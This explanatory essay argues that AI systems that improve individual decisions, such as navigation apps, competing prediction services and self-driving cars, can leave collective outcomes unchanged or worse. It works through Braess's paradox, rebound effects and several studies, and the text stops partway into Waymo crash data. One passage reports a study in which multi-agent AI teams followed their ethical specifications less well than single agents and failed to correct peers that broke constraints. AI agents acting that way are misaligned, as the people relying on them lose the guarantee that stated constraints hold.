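# Why better individual AI decisions need not make the overall system better

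## What it means for decisions to improve while the system does not

Developers usually judge an AI system by collecting a set of cases, such as X-ray images, loan applications or route requests, comparing each answer with the best one available, and reporting how far the system beats whatever people used before. This is a per-decision evaluation, which scores an AI system's decisions one at a time while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. For a translation or a chess puzzle, that is nearly all anyone needs to know. But many AI systems work inside something larger, such as a road network, a health service or a market. There, the system outcome matters, which is the result for everyone affected after all users have adopted the AI and others have responded.

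An AI can do well on the per-decision evaluation, with no bug and nobody abusing it, while the system outcome improves less than the test suggested, stays the same or gets worse. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, attribute this gap to researchers' habit of training and testing AI against a world that stays still, such as a benchmark, even though people, institutions and other algorithms react when the AI improves.

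### The direct effect and the response effect

Write W for the system outcome, d for the quality of the AI's decisions and b for everyone else's behaviour: how much they buy or travel, how carefully they work, what prices they set. A 0 marks the situation before the better AI arrives and a 1 the situation afterwards. The change that matters is W(d1, b1) − W(d0, b0). It splits in two if one adds and subtracts an imaginary halfway point, W(d1, b0), where decisions are better and nobody has reacted yet:

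W(d1, b1) − W(d0, b0) = [W(d1, b0) − W(d0, b0)] + [W(d1, b1) − W(d1, b0)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, the change that better decisions would bring if nobody else changed their behaviour. The second is the response effect, the further change that occurs as people, firms or other agents react. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any W, whether those reactions help or hurt.

Take an invented case. A scheduling assistant for clinics would save patients 100,000 hours of waiting a year if everyone kept their old habits. Shorter queues then attract extra visits, which add back 60,000 hours. The direct effect is 100,000 hours saved, the response effect is 60,000 hours lost, and the clinics end up 40,000 hours better off. A test that replays last year's appointments would report 100,000. (The extra visits may be worth having, of course, and a W that counts only waiting time would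 miss that. Much of the argument in real cases is about what belongs in W.)

Economists have a statistical version of this split. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) studies experiments in markets where prices adjust until supply meets demand. The direct effect is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people, holding market prices fixed. The indirect effect arises because the treatment changes how much people want to buy or sell, which moves the price and so changes everyone's outcome. The less buyers and sellers react to price, the further the price has to move to clear the market, and the larger the indirect effect. The sum of the two effects approximates the effect of treating everyone instead of no one, but an ordinary randomised trial recovers only the direct effect. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) makes a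 similar distinction for markets with a central allocation rule. Its direct effect holds the rule at its starting point, and its indirect effect covers the rest.

The direct effect, as Munro and colleagues define it, covers only what happens to the treated person. It leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on someone other than the person it was made for. Externalities are another reason a test result can differ from the effect on the system, even when nobody changes their behaviour in response. Suppose an AI advises doctors on antibiotics and correctly picks a stronger drug that gets a patient well a day sooner. Each such prescription also helps resistant bacteria to spread. If the patient gains 3 units and future patients lose 5 between them, a test that scores the patient's recovery records +3, while the net effect on the system is −2, although the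 advice was right for the patient. The total change is therefore the sum of the gain to the person served (which the test measures), the externality and the response effect.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) shows this formally in a model where a decision-maker relies on information from parties with a stake in the decision. Competition between those parties makes the decision more accurate, yet total welfare can be higher with a single, persuasive informant if that informant gains enough from the action it argues for. The paper restricts this conclusion to cases where the payoffs are real social stakes and not transfers. The restriction matters because one could object that a lobbyist's gain should not count toward welfare.

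### How people, firms and algorithms respond

Responses come in three kinds. The first, induced demand, is extra use of something because it has become cheaper, safer or easier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of public comments, applications and legal filings. People could always send hundreds of these, but the work involved kept the numbers down. AI removes that work, and the submissions can overwhelm the offices that must read them, even if each one is well drafted.

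People may also change how they work or where they turn for help. Trivedi and colleagues mention pilots, whose flying skills can decline when they rely heavily on autopilot. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) models a subtler case in which users choose between an AI and an online forum. A forum is useful because other people use it, so everyone who leaves for the AI makes the forum a little worse for those who stay. The AI can go for long periods without new training. Under some conditions, users as a group end up worse off than if the AI had never existed, even though it can offer an individual user more than the forum does.

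The remaining kind is a change in strategy, in which rivals and trading partners, or their software, act differently because the AI has changed which actions benefit them. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027 when competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' software responds by overbooking. Although every program does its job, hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants.

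Trivedi and colleagues sort such adaptations by whether people, institutions or algorithms adapt. Sorting by what changes is more useful for measurement, because different changes require different methods to detect. An investigator must count trips or filings to detect induced demand, observe people at work to detect a change in skill or attention, and watch competitors to detect a change in strategy. One deployment can easily cause more than one of these changes.

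The overall result depends on the size of the response. If the direct effect is a gain of 100, a response effect of −40 shrinks the gain to 60, −100 eliminates it, and −130 leaves the system worse off than before. When the response is extra use, economists call it rebound if it cancels part of the gain and backfire if it exceeds the gain. A planner who expects the gain to shrink should discount the forecast and may still want the AI, but one who expects a reversal has a reason not to deploy it in that form. The response can also be positive, because people sometimes adapt in ways that add to the direct effect.

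### Errors, wrong goals and bad outcomes

Two more familiar failures can look like this problem. The AI may make errors, such as misreading a scan, in which case its decisions were never better. Or it may have a wrongly specified goal and pursue a stand-in for what the person wants, such as clicks instead of satisfaction. To distinguish these failures from the problem treated here, one can check whether the person served would be better off by their own standard if everybody else's behaviour stayed fixed. If not, the trouble lies in the AI's competence or its goal. If so, and the system outcome still gets worse, the cause must be an externality or a response by others.

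*Thinking About Risks From AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that analysts have mostly sorted AI's harms into deliberate misuse and accidental failure. AI could also cause harms that fit neither category, such as destabilising nuclear deterrence.

Großmann warns against concluding from a bad outcome that an AI was faulty. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, it would have done what people wanted. If Transformers later contributed to severe social harm, judging the system by its consequences would mean calling it misaligned decades later. Negligence law avoids this problem because liability depends on what a person could have known when they acted. Some researchers do use "misaligned" broadly enough to cover harmful collective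 effects, which removes the distinction between a faulty system and a bad outcome. Großmann argues that misalignment then becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that no independent test could confirm or refute. Trivedi and colleagues hold that a system can match its specification perfectly, including its values, and still make things worse when others around it adapt. A later section covers whether an AI that cared about everyone affected would escape the problem.

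### A worked example: three competing prediction services

A change in strategy is the hardest response to follow by intuition. The standard tool for analyzing it is the Nash equilibrium from game theory, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. It describes where behavior settles, and the outcome may be poor for everyone involved.

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) models firms that compete on accuracy. Suppose three providers serve a group of users whose data look identical, so each provider has to give the whole group the same label. One label is correct for most of the group, and the other is correct for the rest. Each user chooses at random among the providers that label them correctly, or among all three if none does. Each provider wants as many users as it can get.

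Suppose the minority is 35% of the group. If all three providers choose the majority label, each gets a third of the users. A provider that switches to the minority label would get the whole 35%, so one switches. The other two then share the remaining 65% and get 32.5% each. Neither can gain by also switching, because two providers would split the 35% and get 17.5% each. The provider that switched would drop to 33.3% if it went back. At this point no provider gains by switching again, and every user has a provider that labels them correctly.

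Now let the minority be 30%. Prediction has become easier, because the best single label is right for 70% of users and no longer just 65%. With all three on the majority label, each again has a third, and a provider that switched would get only 30%. Nobody switches. Three users in ten get a wrong prediction wherever they go. Checking every possible arrangement shows that neither case has any other equilibrium, apart from which provider takes which role:

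| Providers choosing the majority label | Minority of 35% | Minority of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 33.3% each; one that switches gets 35% | 33.3% each; one that switches gets 30% (**equilibrium**) |
| Two | 32.5% each, and 35% for the third (**equilibrium**) | 35% each, and 30% for the third, which gets 33.3% by switching |
| One | 65%, and 17.5% for each of the others, which get 32.5% by switching | 70%, and 15% for each of the others, which get 35% by switching |
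| None | 33.3% each; one that switches gets 65% | 33.3% each; one that switches gets 70% |

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove the general rule that, with m equally reputable providers and two possible labels, a minority loses its provider once its share falls below 1/m. The threshold is a third for three providers and an eighth for eight. With two providers it is one half, which no minority can exceed, so the reversal cannot occur and better prediction helps as usual.

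Comparing 35% with 30% changes both the users and the difficulty of the problem, but an example in the paper keeps the users the same and improves only what the providers know about them. Sixty per cent of users have one label and 40% have the other, and at first the providers cannot tell the users apart. Two of the three providers choose the majority label and the third chooses the minority label, so every user can find a correct prediction. Better data then divide the users into two equally large groups, with minorities of 40% and 20%. The Bayes risk, which is the lowest error rate a single provider could reach, falls from 40% to 30%. But 20% is below the one-third threshold, so all three providers choose the majority label in that group, and 10% of all users now get a wrong prediction from everyone. W, the share of users who get a correct prediction from at least one provider, starts at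 1, would stay at 1 if the providers kept their old labels, and falls to 0.9 once they adjust. In the decomposition, the direct effect is therefore zero and the whole loss comes from the providers' response, while a per-decision evaluation of the best single predictor shows a gain of ten percentage points.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated competition on real images. They treated 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, as users, and had three to eight simulated providers build simple classifiers on features from five existing neural networks. Users chose between providers with a little random noise. In a task with two categories and three providers, features from the network VGG16 left users with fewer errors than features from AlexNet, although VGG16's were clearly worse for a provider working alone. With five or eight providers, AlexNet's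 features led to fewer errors than those of the stronger ResNet50, but with three or four providers, ResNet50's did better. The reversal therefore isn't limited to one simple example, but it is hard to predict when it will happen. Nobody has shown the effect at this level of detail in a live market.

The result depends heavily on the rule for users whom every provider gets wrong. At 30%, each provider's third of the market includes ten percentage points of misserved users who picked it at random. *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) instead assumes that such users go without any service. Three providers on the majority label then get only 23.3% each, so one of them does better by switching to the minority's 30%, and the failure at 30% disappears. It returns when the minority's share falls below a quarter, which is the threshold for three providers under this rule. For two providers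 the threshold is a third, so the reassuring exception for two providers no longer holds.

Einav and Rosenfeld's own experiments had mixed results. They started simulated providers on the same most-accurate classifier, using two sets of criminal-justice records and one of census data, and let them respond to one another. With linear classifiers, the share of users served, meaning those for whom at least one provider was right, rose by between 17% and 64%, a large positive response effect. They also varied how many features the providers could use. Before anyone responded, more features meant more users served. After two providers had responded, providers restricted to two features served everyone, while providers with all the features served 84%.

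In both papers, then, competition itself still looks beneficial. In the equal-provider, two-label model, three competing firms never leave more users with a wrong prediction than one firm would. But better prediction can remove the extra benefit of having firms that disagree. That benefit depends on users being able to find out which firm is right about them, perhaps by trying several services. If they could not, a provider would gain nothing by serving the minority, and the good outcome at 35% would never arise. Providers in the model also choose only a predictor, not prices or data collection, and they all receive every improvement at once. The exception for two providers holds only if users trust both equally. When Jagadeesan and colleagues gave one of the two a stronger reputation, the reversal appeared in one of the three settings they tried.

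*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a theoretical market in which two platforms each choose one generative AI model to offer to two equally large types of user. At first the platforms choose different models, each type of user goes to the one that suits it, and average quality for users is 0.85. Then a new model becomes available that is better on average than either of the old ones. Neither platform has to adopt it, but both do, and average quality falls slightly, to 0.84.

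### When better decisions do add up

Per-decision gains carry over to the system in full when the externality and the response are both zero. The gain to the person served is then the whole direct effect, and the direct effect is the whole change. A tool that helps someone proofread a private diary nearly meets both conditions. Whether the conditions hold often depends more on circumstances than on the AI. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete repeatedly for a resource of limited capacity. The most sophisticated groups almost never overloaded it when there was room for more than about 60% of them at once. When there was room for fewer than half, they overloaded it more often than the simplest group did. With ample capacity, one agent's use does little harm to the others, so the externality mostly disappears.

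Wei and colleagues prove a related result for markets. When a new platform enters with its own best choice of model, users are at least as well off as before, provided no existing platform then has a reason to change.

Gains also add up when one decision-maker controls everything and pursues one shared goal. Better information cannot hurt such a decision-maker, who can always ignore it. If a single owner ran all three prediction services and wanted as many users as possible to get a correct answer, it would keep one service on the minority label at 35%, at 30% and at 5%. But giving a team one goal at the top does not ensure that every member acts on it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams of AI agents 12 tasks to carry out as a consultancy or a software company. The teams met business goals better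 than single agents but followed their ethical specifications less well. Agents that worked on a narrow piece of the problem overlooked constraints that applied to the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that did not.

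## Navigation apps that find each driver the fastest route

A navigation app such as Google Maps or Waze handles each request separately. It estimates how long each road takes in current traffic and recommends the route with the shortest total time. A per-decision evaluation would replay a day of recorded traffic and count the minutes saved. But every car slightly delays the others on its road. The replay leaves out this effect because recorded travel times stay the same whichever route is tested. When an app gives many drivers the same advice, the added cars slow the roads it recommends.

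### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which a new road makes everyone's journey take longer. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) uses a version with round numbers. Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each takes 45 minutes however many cars use it.

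The drivers split evenly. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, a trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching routes.

Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to go Start–A–B–End uses both narrow roads, at 20 minutes each, and arrives in 40 minutes instead of 65. Others follow, and once all 4,000 drive this way, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. A driver who switched back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Every driver's trip now takes 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut opened, although none of them made a mistake.

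Two real cases resemble this. Stuttgart expanded its road network in the 1960s, and traffic improved only after the city closed a section of new road. When New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, congestion in the area fell. Neither case is proof, since some drivers may have stayed at home.

Whether the shortcut helps depends on the amount of traffic. If only 2,000 people made the trip, it would take 55 minutes without the shortcut and 40 with it. With 3,000 drivers, the trip would take the same time either way.

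### When only some drivers have the app

Suppose the shortcut has always existed but runs through back streets that only an app shows. A share q of the 4,000 drivers have the app and take the shortcut. The rest split evenly between the two old routes, as before. Each narrow road then carries all the app users and half of the others, which is 2,000(1 + q) cars, and takes 20 + 20q minutes. App users drive along both narrow roads and need 40 + 40q minutes. Everyone else drives along one narrow and one wide road and needs 65 + 20q. The average over all drivers is

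q(40 + 40q) + (1 − q)(65 + 20q) = 65 − 5q + 20q²

| Share with the app (q) | App users, minutes | Other drivers, minutes | Saved by having the app | Average, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (the first user) | 65 | 25 | 65 |
| 1/8 | 45 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 64.7 |
| 1/4 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 65 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 75 | 15 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 85 (the last driver without it) | 5 | 80 |

However many drivers use the app, those with it travel at least five minutes faster than those without it. Average travel time improves only slightly, is shortest when one driver in eight has the app, and is longer than with no app once more than a quarter of drivers have it. When more than five-eighths have it, even the app's users need more than the 65 minutes that everyone needed before. Any one of them would still take longer without the app, because the old routes have become even slower.

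One can see where the loss comes from by following a single new user. Switching to the shortcut saves that driver 25 − 20q minutes. It also puts one more car on a second narrow road, where 2,000(1 + q) others each lose a hundredth of a minute, or 20 + 20q minutes between them. The two amounts are equal at q = 1/8, when 500 people have the app. Every later user costs the other drivers more than the app saves that user. This is an externality, and it accounts for the whole loss. The response effect is zero here, because drivers without the app never change their route and nobody makes extra trips. (A congestion charge would make drivers pay for the delay they cause; a later section takes that up.)

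A test on traffic recorded before the app existed would show it saving each of the 4,000 drivers 25 minutes, for an average trip of 40 minutes. When all of them use the app, the average trip actually takes 80 minutes. Testing on up-to-date traffic is better but doesn't fix the problem, since even the last driver to adopt the app saves five minutes by using it. Better data wouldn't help either, because the app in this example already has the exact state of every road, and the shortcut really is the fastest route for each driver who asks.

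Both the size and the direction of the effect depend on the roads. If the wide roads took 40 minutes, the average would be 60 + 20q², and even the first users would raise it. If they took an hour or more, the average would never rise above its starting point, however many drivers used the app. The example shows that good individual advice can slow everyone down, but not how often it does.

### How large the loss can be

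Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, compare the total travel time when all drivers take the quickest route for themselves, given what the others do, with the total when a traffic controller assigns routes to make it as low as possible. They show that if the delay on each road is a linear function of the number of cars on it, the first total is at most 4/3 of the second.

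In the example with 45-minute roads, a controller could minimize the average trip by sending one driver in eight over the shortcut, for an average of 64.7 minutes. The selfish average of 80 minutes is 1.24 times as long. With 40-minute roads, the selfish average is still 80 minutes, but a controller would leave the shortcut empty, for an average of 60. That ratio is exactly 4/3, so no tighter general bound is possible. The bound also applies when comparing drivers who use apps with uninformed drivers, because a controller could have assigned the same routes that the uninformed drivers take. Under the same assumptions, giving every driver perfect guidance therefore cannot lengthen the average trip by more than a third.

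The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Each driver has to be a negligible part of the traffic, and the number of trips has to stay fixed, which rules out induced demand. The networks also have no capacity limits, as Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) point out in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*. The most important assumption is that delay rises linearly with traffic. Real roads flow freely over a wide range of traffic levels and then clog quickly, and Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio has no upper limit for delays of that shape.

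Suppose one road always takes an hour, while another takes x¹⁰⁰ hours when a share x of all drivers use it. The second road is almost instantaneous until it is nearly full. It never takes more than an hour, so everyone chooses it, and every trip takes an hour. A controller who sent 5% of the drivers along the first road would cut the time on the second to about 21 seconds, and the average trip to a little over three minutes. The 5% would be no worse off, since their trips already took an hour.

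A weaker guarantee holds for all such delays. Selfish drivers together never spend more time than a controller would need to route twice as many cars. The result is useful for deciding whether to widen the roads or manage the traffic, but not for predicting an individual driver's delay.

### Can information hurt the drivers who receive it?

In the 4,000-driver example, people without the app are harmed first. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) models drivers in groups that know different sets of roads, where each group settles on the quickest routes it knows. An informational Braess's paradox occurs when one group learns of additional roads and its own trips then take longer. The example meets this stricter definition only when more than 5/8 of the drivers have the app. When between 1/4 and 5/8 have it, the average trip takes longer, but the drivers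 with the app still gain.

Whether the paradox can occur depends on the layout of the road network. Acemoglu and colleagues call a network linearly independent if every route through it contains at least one road that no other route uses. They prove that the paradox cannot occur in such a network, or in several of them joined end to end, whatever the delays on the roads. In every other network, some combination of delays and driver knowledge produces it. Braess's network fails the condition if cars can use the shortcut in both directions, which creates a fourth route, Start–B–A–End, made up entirely of roads that other routes use. Nobody would take that route, which needs 90 minutes, but it still counts because the condition ignores travel times.

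A wider range of road networks is safe when the only change is that the last uninformed group learns everything the others know. In that case, a network is safe as long as no two routes use the same road in opposite directions.

Few real cities have an immune shape, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice and that route guidance may make traffic worse. That conclusion is fair as a claim about what is possible. The theorem guarantees that for each vulnerable map some set of delays would make guidance harmful, but it doesn't give the probability that a real city's streets have such delays. More reassuringly, the same paper shows that a mixture of informed and uninformed drivers does not raise the worst-case ratio when the comparison is with the best assignment that keeps all drivers on roads they know.

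A reply, *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019), narrows the claim further. Ring-shaped networks are immune, and so is every network under a different definition of performance that is closer to the one in Braess's original paradox. So part of the dispute is about whose travel time should count.

All of these results describe traffic that has already settled into a stable pattern. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) examined whether live information would keep drivers from settling into the bad pattern. It modelled individual cars on Braess's network, with some drivers relying on their own past trips and others on the kind of information an app provides. The related paper *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) reports that the paradox can still occur with either kind of information.

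### Simulated cities

Drivers without an app don't use the roads especially well either, because they stick to habitual routes that work badly when conditions change. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a study that used Waze data to model traffic during the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. Drivers who kept to their usual routes needed up to 7% longer than drivers who each took their own fastest route, and also up to 7% longer than drivers directed to the routes that were best for everyone. In this case, giving each driver their own fastest route seems to have achieved most of the possible time savings.

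Route guidance can also reduce air pollution for people outside the cars. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulates traffic and air pollution in the Swiss village of Schattdorf. Without rerouting, nitrogen dioxide was highest around a cluster of streets in the south-west. Rerouting 5% of vehicles every six minutes largely removed this hotspot, and raising the share to 10% or 15% changed little, because few cars still had a faster alternative. The result comes from a single simulation run in a village chosen for its parallel roads, and a village with one main road would have little to gain.

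Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on the effects of rising app use in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*. They took trips in Florence, Milan and Rome from GPS records of private cars, requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, and fed the routes into a traffic simulator. For each service, they raised the share of cars following its advice from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, running the simulation ten times at each step. The other cars took a distorted version of the fastest route, to imitate drivers who know the city only roughly.

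In heavy traffic, a little guidance lowered carbon dioxide emissions everywhere. What happened next depended on the city:

- In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept improving matters up to full adoption, where emissions were 19–22% lower than with no guidance. With Mapbox and Bing Maps the reduction peaked at about 12% and then slipped to 9%.
- In Florence the benefit was greatest when 70–80% of cars followed the advice, and it shrank beyond that.
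- In Rome the best share was only 20% for Bing Maps and 40% for Google Maps. At high adoption, emissions rose above the level without guidance, by 9.1% for Bing Maps, 4.6% for Mapbox, 2.2% for Google Maps and 0.5% for TomTom's fastest-route service.

Cornacchia and colleagues' explanation is that similar requests get similar routes, so traffic moves onto fewer roads as more drivers follow the apps. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by up to 14%. In Florence the extra cars went to a main road that had room for them, while in Rome they went to roads that were already busy. A simulation on an artificial grid supports this explanation. Emissions kept falling as routes became more alike when there was a single stream of cars, but the improvement levelled off when two streams crossed in the middle.

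Results for TomTom's eco-routing service, which weighs fuel use as well as time, followed much the same curve as those for the other services, although in Rome they kept improving up to 70% adoption. Weighing fuel use did not remove the effect, because the cars still converged on the same fuel-efficient routes.

The Roman result calls for some caution. Full adoption of Google Maps raised Rome's emissions by 2.4% even in light traffic, when there is little congestion, and by about as much in heavy traffic. Much of that increase may therefore come from the routes themselves, or from how the simulator handles them, rather than from crowding. By contrast, Bing Maps raised emissions by 1.6% in light traffic and 9.1% in heavy traffic. The routes also reflected typical conditions for the time of day rather than live traffic, so no service could steer cars away from a jam that its own advice had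 just created. Cornacchia and colleagues expect constant feedback between apps and drivers to make concentration worse, but it could as easily spread the cars out again, and the simulations can't show which would happen.

Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, simulated traffic in which drivers could change route during the trip. Traffic flowed best when 30–60% of drivers did so. They also modelled congestion as an infection that passes from road to road, and found that it spread least, relative to how fast it cleared, when 40% of drivers changed route.

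The average trip can be quickest when only some drivers use a navigation app, but the loss from going past that level may be tiny. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models a short one-lane road that can take 900 cars an hour and a longer two-lane road that can take 1,800. Without the app, a third of drivers choose the short road. With 1,500 cars an hour and users who always follow the app, the average trip is quickest when 27.5% of drivers use it. From about 29.6% onwards, the two roads take equally long and additional users change nothing. Average travel time follows a parabola up to that point, so going past the optimum loses less than 1% of the time the app has saved. In this case, the app shortens the average trip at any level of use.

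With 2,100 cars an hour, however, the app causes a queue at the entrance to the short road, even though the two roads together could carry 2,700. The short road starts with about 693 cars an hour, and once about 15% of drivers have the app, its advice has filled the road to its limit of 900. The app keeps recommending the road because it is still quicker for those who get in. The model's travel times leave out the wait at the entrance, which a real app might well include. The queue grows without end in the equations, but it levelled off when Toso and colleagues simulated individual cars.

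In that second simulation, total travel time on the two roads fell when many drivers had the app, because fewer cars were getting onto them. An analyst looking only at those roads would have wrongly reported an improvement.

### Google's ten-city experiment

Simulations depend on assumptions about drivers, so a test on real streets is much stronger evidence. Google ran such a test in ten large US cities and published it in *Nature Cities*. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the design and main results.

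In each city, the researchers picked roughly 100 regularly congested road segments and changed the routing software to treat them as slower than they were. A driver whose fastest route crossed one of these segments got a different recommendation only if there was an alternative with a similar travel time on similar types of road. The change altered the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips.

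The six-month experiment used a switchback design, which turns a change on and off for a whole city in alternating periods. The modified software ran one day and the ordinary software the next. Giving the new routes to randomly chosen drivers would have been simpler, but it would have hidden the benefit, because cars leaving a crowded road also speed it up for the comparison group.

On the targeted segments, speeds rose by about 2% (the median estimate across cities) and fuel consumption per distance fell by 0.5–1.0%. Speeds across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, are the fairer measure. They rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. In Atlanta, cars moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each of which took only a few extra cars.

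The reduction in travel times was small, at 0.7%, or about 13 seconds on a half-hour trip, according to an SFGate article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). The effect was largest where the team targeted highways, as in Los Angeles, where highway speeds rose by about 4.6%. The accounts differ on emissions. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, while SFGate gives about 1,000 metric tons a year, which it compares to the emissions of some 200 vehicles.

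Even so, the result matters because the change was so slight and delayed the diverted drivers so little. It shows that ordinary routing, which optimises each trip separately, had left room for improvement. Theory predicts this, because when drivers all choose their own fastest route, the routes in use between two places end up taking about the same time. Moving a few cars from one route to another therefore adds almost no time to those drivers' trips, while the many who stay on the crowded road all benefit, like the 95% in the example with the hour-long road. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González reached a compatible conclusion by simulating a central routing scheme, which saved significant travel time even when it gave only moderate weight to the social good.

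The experiment does not show whether navigation apps have made traffic better or worse, because drivers on the comparison days used the normal version of Google Maps and no city spent a day without guidance. The results are consistent with apps having already done a lot of good and being able to do slightly more, but also with apps having done harm. In the 4,000-driver example, moving a few people off the shortcut would help both at q = 1/5, where the average is still better than with no app, and at q = 1, where it is far worse.

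Filling that gap would mean switching guidance off across a city for some time. Cornacchia and colleagues think large trials on real roads are hard to justify, partly because drivers would have to consent. Google evidently ran a milder trial, though SFGate reports that the company declined to comment on whether it had told drivers or city authorities.

The effects on residents are also unclear, because Arora and Kreidieh report speed and fuel use but not noise or accidents on the streets that took the extra cars. Choosing alternatives of a similar road type should have kept most of those cars out of quiet neighbourhoods.

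The design also could not detect induced demand, because few people would start driving to work if the roads were only half a per cent faster on alternate days. Co-author Alexandre Bayen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told SFGate that the team had deliberately worked "at the margin". He said that if rerouting succeeded too well, more people would start driving and the benefit would disappear.

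## Self-driving cars that are safer per mile but may add miles

Bayen's worry that faster roads attract more drivers applies with more force to self-driving cars. They relieve people of driving altogether, and they can travel with nobody inside. Safety researchers usually judge them by crashes per mile, a measure that scores the driving and takes the number of miles as given. The harm to a city depends on both:

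total harm = harm per mile × miles driven

A better driver lowers the harm per mile, but if that driver also makes car travel easier, people may travel more miles.

### How easier travel adds miles

A driver has to buy fuel, spend time, watch the road and accept some risk of a crash. In a self-driving car, a passenger can work or sleep on the way, so the travel time is less of a burden. Trips that were not quite worth the trouble, such as visiting a friend across town on a weeknight, become worthwhile. Some bus passengers switch to the car, and over several years some households may move farther from work. The extra car travel is called induced demand, and every choice behind it can be sensible for the person making it.

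Suppose harm per mile falls by a fraction s and miles rise by a fraction g. The new total, as a share of the old one, is (1 − s)(1 + g). If miles had stayed the same, the saving would have been s, which is the direct effect. The extra miles add back (1 − s)g, which is the response effect. Rebound, R, is the share of the expected saving that the extra miles cancel:

R = (1 − s)g / s

Backfire (R above 1) occurs when miles exceed 1/(1 − s) times their old level. If harm per mile falls by 20% and miles rise by 10%, total harm is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of its old level, so R is 40%. Backfire would require miles to rise by more than 25%. Large improvements are much harder to cancel. If harm per mile falls by 90%, miles would have to increase tenfold.

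The energy saving per mile may be modest, so extra travel could raise total energy use, an effect called backfire. Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, predicted that an average household would travel between 2% and 47% more, and considered backfire most likely in higher-income groups. If energy use per mile fell by 20%, for example, total energy use would be 18% lower with 2% more travel and 18% higher with 47% more.

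Rebound estimates are rough even for ordinary cars. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) uses a long-run figure of about 32% for road transport, but reports that the studies behind such figures differ by a factor of two and that no estimates specific to AI exist yet.

### Traffic that grows with the roads

The best-known evidence for induced demand comes from road building. In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that when a city adds road capacity, traffic grows in proportion, until rush-hour traffic is as slow as before. Amedi, an economist at the Bank of Israel, expresses this as an elasticity, ρ, which is the percentage by which traffic rises when road capacity rises by 1%. Any ρ above 0 indicates induced demand, and Downs's "fundamental law" is the case where ρ equals 1.

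*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) found that traffic on interstate highways in US cities rose in proportion to their total lane length, and probably slightly less than proportionally on other roads. The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, commercial vehicles and people who moved to the area. Very little of it had shifted from other types of road. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports that later studies found nearly the same one-for-one relationship in the United States and Japan, and concludes that widening urban highways is futile.

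That conclusion is too strong, because even if speeds end up where they started, more people are making trips that they value. *Downs's law under the lens of theory* also challenges the law itself. It works through a series of city models, with features such as rents, incomes and commuting from suburbs, and proves in each that more road capacity lowers congestion in the long run despite the induced travel. This result can fit the data. If ρ were 0.9, new roads would relieve congestion slightly, but it would be hard to distinguish 0.9 from 1 statistically.

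Self-driving cars add traffic without adding roads, so the law does not apply to them directly. But the same mechanism can work in reverse. On a busy road, extra robotaxis slow everyone down, and some people then decide not to drive. A city's total traffic should therefore rise by fewer miles than the robotaxis add.

### Fewer crashes per mile

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The most careful independent comparison of its cars with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) first had to make the crash records comparable, because until 2025 federal rules required operators of self-driving cars to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. The researchers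 read descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 159 as reportable or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

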